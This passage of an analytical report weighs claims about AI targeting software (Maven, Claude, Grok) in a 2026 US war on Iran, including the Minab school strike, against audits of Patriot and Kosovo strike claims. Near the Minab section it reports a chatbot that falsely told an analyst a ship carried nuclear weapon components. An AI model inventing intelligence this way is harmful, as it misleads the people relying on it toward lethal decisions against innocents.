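On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek article from November, puts the total after a month at 13,000 targets. Nine months after the attack, there is enough evidence to test much of what officers and executives claimed in the first weeks. Some of that evidence exists only because a missile hit a school on the first morning, which led to several investigations.

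### The claims of March 2026

Less than two weeks into the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" was helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, he also said that AI had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. CSIS credited the Maven Smart System with helping to strike the first day's targets, and called the number of targets a tenfold increase over what had been possible before.

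The full prediction by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, is more modest than the label "first AI war". Small Wars Journal quotes him as describing an operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive with technology, with AI". "More productive" refers to output, and "technology" includes much besides AI. Sankar also noted that operations were still going on.

A more specific comparison attributed to Sankar is that one person can now do in two weeks what took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. That would cut the labor from between 1,300 and 2,600 person-weeks to two, a 650- to 1,300-fold reduction. The comparison is missing from Small Wars Journal's account of the interview, so it deserves less weight than the quotation.

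It also fits poorly with other figures from people who support the system. Drew Cukor estimated that gathering data took up 97 per cent of analysts' time. If software did all of that instantly, the saving would be about 33 times. To reach 650 or 1,300, the remaining analysis would also have to go 20 to 40 times faster. In the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises the saving was a hundredfold. The numbers could all be right if they describe different jobs, since compiling a long list from existing files is much easier to automate than judging whether an entry belongs on it.

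### What Maven does and what people approve

In 2024 Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number had since risen significantly. The data include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box on screen, and analysts check the labels.

The user can then select a detection and ask what could attack it. The program suggests available aircraft or other weapons, ranked by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to do this in "about eight or nine systems", moving detections between them by hand.

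Most first-day targets were probably fixed sites that planners had filed years earlier, rather than targets that turned up during the fighting. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor, 2026), Albergotti wrote that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while Central Command keeps a list of fixed ones that analysts have compiled over decades. Military lawyers review that list, and people check the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. For fixed sites, Maven mainly sorts candidates, recommends which to hit first and matches them with weapons.

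Claude, Anthropic's language model, had the narrower job of scanning and summarising documents and letting analysts question the system in ordinary language. A former technology chief for Maven told Katrina Manson that such models could also look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Times account fits the other descriptions of the system better.

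Nobody disputes that the military used the software. In March 2026 the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Claude because Anthropic had refused to lift its ban on using the model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the official responsible for replacing it, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor for its classified systems, though he had every reason to play down that dependence. In June the government stated in a lawsuit that the military had also used Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's AI company, for strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

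### The first day beside earlier first days

CSIS's "tenfold" figure implies that US forces could manage about 100 targets a day before Maven, but earlier wars suggest they could manage more. David Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 air war against Iraq, later counted about 150 separate targets in its first 24 hours. The experts RTÉ cited put the first day in Iran at roughly twice the scale of "Shock and Awe" in 2003, which implies about 500 targets for the 2003 attack if they were comparing targets and not sorties or bombs.

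| Campaign | Targets struck | Period | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 1991, opening | About 150 | 1 day | 150 |
| Iraq 2003, "Shock and Awe" | About 500 (implied) | 1 day | 500 |
| Gaza 2023, opening | 3,600 | 100 hours | 864 |
| Iran 2026, opening | 1,000 | 1 day | 1,000 |
| Gaza 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 days | 429 |
| Iran 2026, Operation Epic Fury | 13,000 | 38 days | 342 |

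By these figures, the number of opening-day targets more than tripled between 1991 and 2003, before any army had Maven. Guided bombs explain much of that increase, because one aircraft could now hit several targets in a flight, whereas several aircraft had once attacked a single target. The number then doubled between 2003 and 2026, but how much AI contributed is unknown because so much else had changed.

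The tenfold claim may still be right about something narrower, such as how many new targets a staff can work up in a day. In Manson's book, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that image recognition had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had made it five times faster again. The official was describing the staff's speed, but CSIS applied the tenfold figure to a count of strikes, which also depends on aircraft and missiles.

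### Thirteen thousand targets and a capacity of five thousand a day

The system's capacity is usually stated as 5,000 targets a day, which reflects a tenfold and then a fivefold gain from 100 a day. During the war, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets within 38 days, according to the Washington Institute. That is about 340 a day, or 7 per cent of the stated capacity.

O'Connor gives the same total for one month, which would raise the daily average to about 430. Leaving out the first day instead lowers it to about 320 over the other 37 days. The choice of dates makes little difference, since every version of the average is below a tenth of capacity and well below the first day's rate. The average is also no higher than the rate Israel kept up in Gaza in 2023, though Israeli aircraft had a far shorter flight.

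The capacity figure may count each time staff process a target, and they might process the same mobile launcher many times before anyone can attack it. Even so, the gap suggests that something other than the supply of targets limited the campaign, possibly a shortage of missiles, much as Ukraine was short of shells. By late July the campaign was on hold amid concern about depleted stocks, including Tomahawk cruise missiles and JASSMs, which aircraft launch from a distance, according to Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026).

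The number of targets worth hitting was another limit. O'Connor writes that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". This comes from an Axios report, which Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) relays in more detail. According to Axios, Cooper was speaking of a limited two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for much of the Gulf's oil. He said that about 20 per cent of the targets from Epic Fury remained, and that attacking them would mean going back to major combat.

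So the United States had not run out of targets in Iran as a whole. If the 13,000 made up the other 80 per cent, about 3,000 targets remained on the list. Cooper advised that the smaller campaign had reached the limit of its usefulness, and President Trump paused the strikes on 24 July. Faster targeting could not remove that limit, because it came from what the president was willing to attack. In Gaza, by contrast, Habsora had let the Israeli army refill its target bank, partly because commanders accepted the homes of junior militants as targets.

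### The case for the system

The Washington Institute's article is the most useful defence of AI in the war because it goes beyond the number of strikes. Patricia Brennan, a lieutenant colonel on an Air Force fellowship at the institute, wrote it in November 2026. She argues that the war showed the benefits of decades of American investment in shortening the kill chain, as software combined hundreds of intelligence sources into recommendations faster than ever before. But she also warns that analysts need to know when to question a recommendation.

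Her best example is about getting intelligence to pilots and has little to do with choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, said that AI had cut the time for getting intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers 170 to 250 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, and about 400 metres in three seconds, so a warning about a missile battery on its route is far more useful if it arrives within seconds. If a pilot turned away in time because of such a warning, AI had a beneficial effect on the fighting that a count of targets would not show.

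Conley's figure is a commander's estimate, not a published measurement. It could be checked against message logs and losses to Iranian air defences with and without the tool. It still seems plausible, since software reliably outperforms a chain of people at tasks like passing on messages.

Cooper's claim about the campaign's effect is harder to accept. He said that US forces had achieved their objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power outside its borders and threaten the region. "Degraded" could describe almost any level of remaining strength. In July, Iran and the United States exchanged strikes for nearly two weeks, as far away as Jordan. Iran may have fired fewer missiles than it would have without Epic Fury, but no published analysis isolates how much AI-supported strikes contributed to any such reduction.

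### Speed and victory

*A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) found in June that the United States had achieved none of Trump's stated goals. In late August, *After six months of war in Iran* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that there was still no way out in sight, although Trump had repeatedly said that the war was won or a deal almost complete. The same week, the strategist John Arquilla wrote in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that air power had failed yet again, even with AI's help, and made this his main example. Khamenei's son now leads Iran, which in late November was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that risked using the strait.

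The sharpest explanation in O'Connor's article comes from Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment. He thinks that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not bear this out. He said the systems do not address whether more strikes lead to success. This seems a fairer diagnosis than the headline's claim that AI betrayed the war, since other former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what it was programmed to do.

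The failure is also limited evidence about AI. US bombing had often failed to produce a settlement long before the military used AI, as O'Connor notes of Korea and Vietnam. The war refutes the idea that striking 1,000 targets a day would be enough to win, but it does not show that Maven made the result worse. Without Maven, the United States might have struck fewer targets and reached the same deadlock.

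### The school in Minab

At about 10.45 on the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May Cooper said the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. It adds that the weapon was a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war fires.

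People suspected AI within days. The public had just learned that the military used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a public dispute. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what part AI had played. The New York Times reported on 11 March that the investigators had also examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame.

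On 18 March Albergotti concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong. Former officers and people familiar with the bombing had told him that the people who built the target lists were at fault. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also found that, contrary to widespread first reports, a chatbot like Claude had apparently not been decisive.

There is strong evidence of bad data. US databases had for years listed the compound as a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the building had once belonged to the Guard. Commercial satellite images indicate that by 2017 new walls and entrances had separated the school from the base next door. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a picture from 1 December 2025, three months before the attack, of people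 in front of the walled-off building. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the database that supplies targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Human reviewers had therefore repeatedly missed the school even without time pressure.

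Later reporting undercut parts of both March accounts. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarised it for Gizmodo. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, though it was unclear why. The officials listed over-reliance on Maven among the failures behind the strike, along with bad intelligence and old satellite images.

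Albergotti's sources were right about who made the original mistake but wrong to clear AI of blame, because software can pass on an old error and make people less likely to look for it. CSIS's assurance that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor" does not fit this case.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with what the officials described. Nobody has alleged that Maven malfunctioned, and people familiar with the contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. But the denial also limits the credit Palantir can take, because a program that sorts 1,000 candidates in minutes without checking whether the entries are still true saves only sorting time. Palantir has since added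 features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, a check that could well have saved the school. A person familiar with the work said that these features had already caught some anomalies.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It remains unclear whether that platform was Maven. If it was, the users who expected Maven to flag stale records had good reason. If it was a separate program, the warnings may never have reached the screen where staff made the final list. The answer greatly affects how much blame belongs to the software's design and how much to the commanders.

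There were also fewer people to catch the error. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on these teams reviewed the Minab site. At half an hour per target, one person would need 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour days, to review the first day's list. Ten people would need a little over six days. Commanders knew the date of the attack in advance, so they could have made time for this review with the old staff, but Bloomberg's sources said the demand for 1,000 targets in a day had left less time for further confirmation.

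A slower campaign without Maven might also have hit the school, since the database entry would have been the same. But with fewer targets on the first day, the site might have been left off the list, or someone might have had time to check a map. Minab fits well with what Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor. He said that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error.

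Torpey also reports a case that Bloomberg did not cover, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East, supposedly bound for Iran. The AI made up this information itself, whereas at Minab people had supplied the false information years earlier.

### Findings and death tolls

On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab (Lotz 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, that this failure "went beyond mere negligence", and that US forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of striking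 a civilian object.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission worked without American cooperation. Shalev writes that the mission contacted Washington three times and got no reply. Its finding holds whichever software the planners used, because the attacker has the duty to verify a target. The finding is therefore poor evidence about AI, but it undercuts any defence that the computer had recommended the site.

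Published death tolls range from 156 to at least 175. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the highest figure on 11 March. In May, Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gave more than 170, and in November the Iranian state broadcaster gave 168 (Press TV, *Protest performance ‘Remember Minab’ held in Tehran*, 2026).

| Source | Deaths at the school | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
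| The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Klare | Over 170 | Most were students |
| Press TV | 168 | Most were schoolchildren |
| heise online | Over 160 | Not given |
| UN mission, in Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156 | 120 |

The two lowest counts are probably the best, because they are the most detailed and come from investigators who reached nearly the same number. An Iranian prosecutor also had no motive to understate the toll. Some reports give 177 or 178, but those figures combine the deaths at Minab with those from a second strike, at Lamerd. Gritten's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) gives 177, and the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives 178.

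The Pentagon had not released its inquiry report by 26 November. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months, while a spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. All public information about Maven's part in the strike therefore comes from anonymous officials, though several news organisations have sources who agree that the data was outdated.

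### What the evidence supports so far

| Level | Claim about Iran | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Maven can fuse data and recommend targets and weapons | Established for those tasks. Nobody has published its error rate in Iran |
| Use | US forces relied on Maven, with Claude inside it | Established, by commanders and by officials who wanted to drop Claude |
| Use | Claude chose the school | Probably false |
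| Use | Maven recommended the school for the first day | Reported by officials involved in the Pentagon review, which is unpublished |
| Output | AI made targeting work faster | Well supported, though the size of the gain is uncertain |
| Output | AI raised the first day's strikes tenfold | Contradicted by the opening of the 2003 war, if "scale" there meant targets |
| Effect | Faster warnings protected aircrews | Plausible, on one commander's word |
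| Effect | AI-supported strikes reduced Iran's attacks | Awaits evidence |
| Effect | Over-reliance on Maven contributed to the Minab strike | Likely, but awaits the Pentagon's report |
| Outcome | AI brought the United States victory | Unsupported. The war was still going on in late November |

The Pentagon's report could answer most of the open questions about Minab if it includes the target file, when staff put the site on the list, and any warnings they saw. Estimating how many of the 13,000 targets the military would have missed without AI would require other records, which Central Command holds and has given no sign of publishing.

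## Patriot missiles in 1991 and tank counts in Kosovo in 1999

Evidence is not yet available for many of the claims about the Iran war, but people have had more than 25 years to gather it on two older claims. One is that American Patriot missiles stopped nearly every Iraqi missile they engaged in the 1991 Gulf War. The other is that NATO aircraft destroyed hundreds of Yugoslav tanks, armoured carriers and guns in Kosovo in 1999. Neither case involved AI, but in both, officials announced figures before anyone could check them, and others checked them later.

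### Forty-one out of forty-two

On 15 February 1991, during the war, President George H. W. Bush visited the Raytheon plant that built the Patriot. He said that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scuds, a Soviet-designed missile, that they had engaged (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, *Remarks to Raytheon Missile Systems Plant Employees*, 1991). He spoke of "a revolution in modern warfare" and told the workers that the system's critics had been wrong, though he acknowledged that not every interception destroyed the missile completely.

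The Patriot, originally an anti-aircraft weapon, explodes near its target and sprays it with pellets, which are likely to destroy a warhead only within about 5 to 10 metres. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to double their range, and the altered missiles usually broke up on re-entry, so the Patriot's radar had to find a warhead among falling debris. At least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots that US and Israeli crews fired went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*.

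After the war the US Army lowered the success rate it claimed for the Patriot from 96 per cent in March 1991 to 69 per cent that May and 59 per cent in April 1992 (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*). The committee puts the last figure at 52 per cent, probably because it leaves out a few Scuds that the Army counted as successes because they missed their targets or exploded weakly.

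Much of the early error came from the Patriot's computer. It recorded a "probable kill" when a missile exploded near the point where the system expected the target to be, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a kill. A crew could therefore see an explosion in the sky and a kill on the screen while the warhead continued towards the city. An Army spreadsheet of engagements, compiled largely from telephone calls, included several in which operators reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched.

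The Army also treated a lack of damage on the ground as evidence of an interception. In Saudi Arabia, however, some units never looked for damage, and many Scuds fell in the desert or the sea. One engineer conducted the main survey, spending 24 days in the country and reaching the sites days or weeks after the impacts.

In September 1992 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, examined the 25 per cent of engagements in which the Army had high confidence that a Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9 per cent of all engagements, or four out of 44. For the other 16 per cent, the evidence showed at most that a Patriot had come close. The 9 per cent is the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, though it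 is often read as the Patriot's success rate. The report's subtitle states that the data to settle the matter do not exist.

### What the television videos showed

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague George Lewis studied footage that news crews had filmed from hotel roofs and that the Army had not used for scoring. A news camera records 30 frames a second, and a Scud at the usual height of interception moved up to 70 metres between frames. The footage therefore cannot distinguish a miss of 10 metres from a hit, but it can show a miss of several hundred metres.

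Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss if the Patriot's fireball first appeared at least three of these jumps away from the Scud. When the fireball covered the Scud, they tracked the falling object afterwards and looked for a flash on the ground. They classed 24 of 32 attempts as clear misses. They scored between 27 and 29 engagements (some videos may show the same one) and found no evidence that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) describes the method.

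Experts whom the GAO consulted in 1992 thought the videos were too poor for counting hits. *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999), by two Raytheon engineers and a physicist, gave the most detailed reply. It argued that the scoring made it almost impossible to credit a Patriot with a success, because a disabled warhead would still fall at the same speed and could produce a flash on impact without exploding. It also reported that in two engagements that looked like clear misses on video, searchers had recovered debris with Patriot fragment holes or Patriot parts in it.

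Sullivan and five other physicists examined the dispute for the American Physical Society and mostly sided with Postol and Lewis. They kept only the 19 failures supported by heavy ground damage or a ground flash, and noted that the Army admitted just 18 failures in all 44 engagements. One of the six had reservations about whether the bright object in the videos was really the warhead. The society offered to combine the footage with the Army's classified data, but the Pentagon declined in 1994.

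Recovered debris suggests that Patriots hit a few warheads, so Postol and Lewis's figure of zero is probably too low. But Bush's figure of one failure in 42 was wrong even by the account of Raytheon's engineers, who accepted eight of the videotaped engagements as failures because the Scuds had caused heavy damage. At least one of the eight came after his speech. The Army's figure of 59 per cent is harder to rule out, but nobody has published the Scud-by-Scud scores that would support it.

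| Audit | What counted as a success | Rate | Wartime claim (98%) divided by this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, April 1992 | Any success, at any level of confidence | 59% | 1.7 |
| US Army, April 1992 | Warheads destroyed or disabled, high confidence | 25% | 3.9 |
| GAO, September 1992 | The same, with strong evidence | 9% | 11 |
| Israel's wartime defence minister and chief of staff, 1993 | Interceptions over Israel | At most 1 in about 16 | At least 16 |
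| Postol and Lewis | Warheads destroyed, on video | 0 of 27 to 29 | No ratio |

An interception did not always protect the people below. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) describes a Patriot that broke a Scud into large pieces over Riyadh. One piece hit an office building, killing one person and injuring many others.

The Army claimed a perfect record again after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, called this "a wild twisting of the facts", according to *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003). An Army report documented 23 Iraqi launches and nine interceptions. The claim and the report could both be true if the Army counted only the missiles that Patriot crews had tried to stop.

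### Tanks, carriers and guns in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999 to end Yugoslav violence against Kosovo's Albanians. On 10 June the Pentagon presented a slide with approximate totals of 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 guns and mortars. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, notes that the slide did not show whether NATO had destroyed these, damaged them or only attacked them. Defense Secretary William Cohen spoke of "destroying" more than half of the artillery in Kosovo and more than a third of the armoured vehicles.

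In September 1999 General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, gave lower figures of 93 tanks, 153 armored personnel carriers, and 389 artillery pieces and mortars. In May 2000 Newsweek published figures of 14 tanks, 18 armored personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces, based on the work of a 30-member team that had searched Kosovo on the ground.

| | Claim, June 1999 | NATO's revised count | Wrecks (Newsweek) | Claim ÷ revised count | Claim ÷ wrecks |
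|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 | 1.3 | 8.6 |
| Armoured carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 | 1.4 | 12 |
| Guns and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 | 1.2 | 22.5 |
| Total | 790 | 635 | 52 | 1.2 | 15 |

NATO's count and Newsweek's differ so much because they measure different things. Brigadier General John Corley, who led NATO's review, counted "successful strikes", in which an aircraft had dropped a weapon on what looked like a valid target and at least two sources agreed, such as a pilot's report and a cockpit video. This is good evidence that a bomb hit something, but much weaker evidence that the target was a working tank or that its crew couldn't repair it afterwards.

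The Independent gives NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which look much like tanks from the air. Investigators found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 strikes on evidence from several sources. They rejected 19 as duplicates and nine as hits on decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* argues that those 60 were probably successful too. That would bring the total to 153, above the original claim of 120.

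Defenders of the Air Force also objected to how Newsweek used the ground survey. According to *True Blue* (2000), in the same magazine, the figures came from a working draft by a team assigned to study what particular munitions had done to the equipment it could find. Corley said the wrecks were missing because the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged vehicles.

Nardulli and colleagues doubt this. The ground team visited almost every site in the pilots' reports and found no drag marks. Yugoslavia had few vehicles that could haul a tank, and using those would have exposed them to attack. The team also found no destroyed equipment around Mount Pastrik, where, according to The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*, NATO had suggested that a B-52 raid killed more than 500 soldiers.

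The most useful independent check is the inventory that Yugoslavia had to submit each year under an arms control agreement. Between the start of 1999 and the start of 2000, its holdings fell by nine tanks, 20 armoured carriers and 15 guns and mortars. These losses are close to the respective counts of 14, 18 and 20 wrecks and far below NATO's revised count. The inventory is not conclusive, because Yugoslavia could have misreported it, replaced some losses or repaired damaged vehicles. But it is consistent with the report that departing Yugoslav units had high morale and plenty of undamaged equipment. The simplest test would have been to count the vehicles as they left Kosovo, but nobody did.

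The wreck count is therefore a much more accurate measure of how much equipment was destroyed. NATO's revised count may be a fair estimate of how often its pilots hit something that looked like their target. Clark correctly presented the revised count as close to the June figures, but it was close only because it used a similarly loose definition of success.

Clark also argued that NATO had "struck enough", since the war had ended on its terms. Stephen Aubin made a similar point for the Air Force side in an exchange of letters with John Barry of Newsweek, arguing that the number of tanks was irrelevant because a combination of pressures had brought victory. Barry answered that if aircraft are poor at finding scattered vehicles in difficult country, the Air Force should admit it and improve. Barry's answer is better for judging the weapon. NATO did win, but the number of Yugoslav ground troops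 in Kosovo more than tripled during the bombing, and the attacks on Albanians continued. The claim about how much the strikes destroyed did not hold up, even though the campaign succeeded. This is roughly the reverse of Iran, where the strikes were real but victory did not follow.

### One target, one bomb

In June 1997 the GAO published an evaluation of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, also titled *Operation Desert Storm* (1997). It concluded that many of the manufacturers' and the Pentagon's claims about laser-guided bombs, the Tomahawk missile and the F-117 stealth aircraft were exaggerated, misleading, at odds with the data or impossible to check. It also found that the bombing had clearly met many of the campaign's objectives but had only partly met others.

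The best-known promise was that guided weapons would need only one bomb per target. According to a GAO summary of the same study, the Pentagon did not achieve this goal, and data from the campaign could not confirm the success rate claimed for guided munitions. Missing the goal matters to planners because an aircraft with two bombs can attack two targets if each needs one bomb, but only one if each needs two.

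Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* complained that the GAO study gave the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs had performed no better than older, cheaper weapons. That would be the wrong lesson, because a weapon can need more than one bomb per target and still need far fewer than its predecessor. The GAO's finding was about how accurately the weapons' backers had described their performance in 1991.

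### What these cases can tell a forecaster

The Patriot, Kosovo and guided-bomb claims are a reasonable comparison for AI claims because they came from similar sources. In each case, the military that used the weapon or the company that built it announced a result based on its own sensors and crews before outsiders had any evidence. The first figure was too high each time, and official revisions lowered it.

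The size of the error depended heavily on how the claims were audited. The original claims were 1.2 to 1.7 times the Army's and NATO's overall revised counts, but about 9 to 22 times the counts supported by wrecks or strong physical evidence. A forecaster who wants to apply such a ratio to an AI claim must first decide what kind of evidence to require.

These three cases are a very small sample, and all concern American-led forces in the 1990s, two of them in the same war. They also came to attention because somebody had corrected them. If officials made 20 wartime claims and 15 were accurate, Congress would be unlikely to hold hearings on those 15, so a reader of audits would find every claim inflated when only a quarter were. The cases therefore show how large the errors can be, but not how often they happen. To learn that, a researcher would need to record claims when they are made and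 then check every one.

The effects of these weapons were also unusually easy to count, because a Scud warhead either explodes or doesn't, and a burnt-out tank stays in place unless someone moves it. Even so, physicists with video of more than half the engagements argued over the Patriot for eight years. AI's contribution to a bombing campaign leaves no physical evidence of its own to inspect, so an exaggerated claim about it could easily last longer than the claims about the Patriot did.

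Investigators did trace one Patriot failure to a software error. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had run continuously for more than 100 hours, while a small calculation error grew until the radar looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong place. The Scud struck a barracks, which made the failure obvious. When targeting software ranks a useful target too low and nobody attacks it, no such event draws attention to the mistake.

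AI systems could be easier to audit than the Patriot in one respect. In 1991 the Army mostly ran its Patriot batteries without data recorders, apparently because it feared the devices would cause malfunctions. An AI targeting platform can log each recommendation and what the user did with it. Auditors would then have far better records than they had for the Patriot, provided the army using the platform keeps the logs and lets outsiders see them.

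## Which claims survived, which failed, and why

The armies in the AI cases have not published logs from their systems, so outsiders know less about these systems than they eventually learned about the Patriot, but they know enough to judge many of the claims.

The table rates what people claimed for each system at the time. A claim is confirmed if sources independent of the speaker support it, or if people with a reason to deny it admitted it. It is partly confirmed if the evidence supports only a weaker version, and contradicted if the evidence points the other way. All other claims are unresolved, including those that nobody has tested. A dash means that no prominent speaker made a claim at that level.

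| Case | Capability | Use | Output | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven from 2017 | Partly confirmed | Confirmed | Unresolved | Unresolved | – |
| Libya 2020 | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Gaza 2021 | Partly confirmed | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Gaza from 2023 | Partly confirmed | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Partly confirmed | – |
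| Ukraine, targeting software | Partly confirmed | Partly confirmed | Partly confirmed | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Ukraine, AI in drones | Partly confirmed | Partly confirmed | Unresolved | Contradicted | – |
| Iran 2026 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Unresolved | Contradicted |

Some scores depend on the exact claim. Ukraine's forces did use Palantir's software, but Karp made the stronger claim that it was responsible for most of their targeting. Both sides in Ukraine use terminal guidance every day, but there is little good evidence of drones that choose their own targets. The claim that AI brought the United States victory in Iran fails because the United States had not won by late November.

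Claims about use held up best. Four of the seven are confirmed, two are partly confirmed and none is contradicted. Four of the seven claims about output hold in part, usually because the software sped up the work, but by less than the speaker suggested. Only one of the eleven claims about effect and outcome holds even in part.

Libya and Gaza are the exceptions. In Libya, even the claim about use is unresolved, while in Gaza from 2023, a claim about effect partly survived. Eight of the eleven claims about effect and outcome are unresolved, and some of these may be true. Claims that a war was the "first" held up worse than claims at any of the five levels. If "first" means the first war in which an army used AI, the claim was already wrong in May 2021.

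### The hardest score

The effect of AI in Gaza from 2023 was the hardest to judge. In 2021 a senior Israeli officer had said that faster target production let the army fight "as long as it needs to". The air force had run out of targets in 2014 and 2021, but in 2023 the AI targeting system Habsora supplied new ones and the bombing continued, which changed the fighting.

There are good reasons for a lower score. The army also said that strikes on Habsora's targets did minimal harm to bystanders, and the death toll is strong evidence against that. Yahli Shereshevsky, a specialist in the law of war at the University of Haifa, regards the main question as open and asks, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), whether states in bitter urban wars would have attacked just as widely without such systems, as far as human capacity allowed.

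Shereshevsky suspects the systems do matter, for a reason their promoters rarely mention. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often left lawful targets alone because they could not get to them all. Software that finds many more targets removes that limit, so an army can cause far more destruction without breaking the law. He says this argument is theoretical.

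"Partly confirmed" still seems the best score, because the claim about keeping the campaign going is separate from the claim about harm, and two earlier campaigns by the same air force support the first claim. Someone else could reasonably choose "unresolved", in which case no claim about effect or outcome would have survived.

### Why early claims were too favourable

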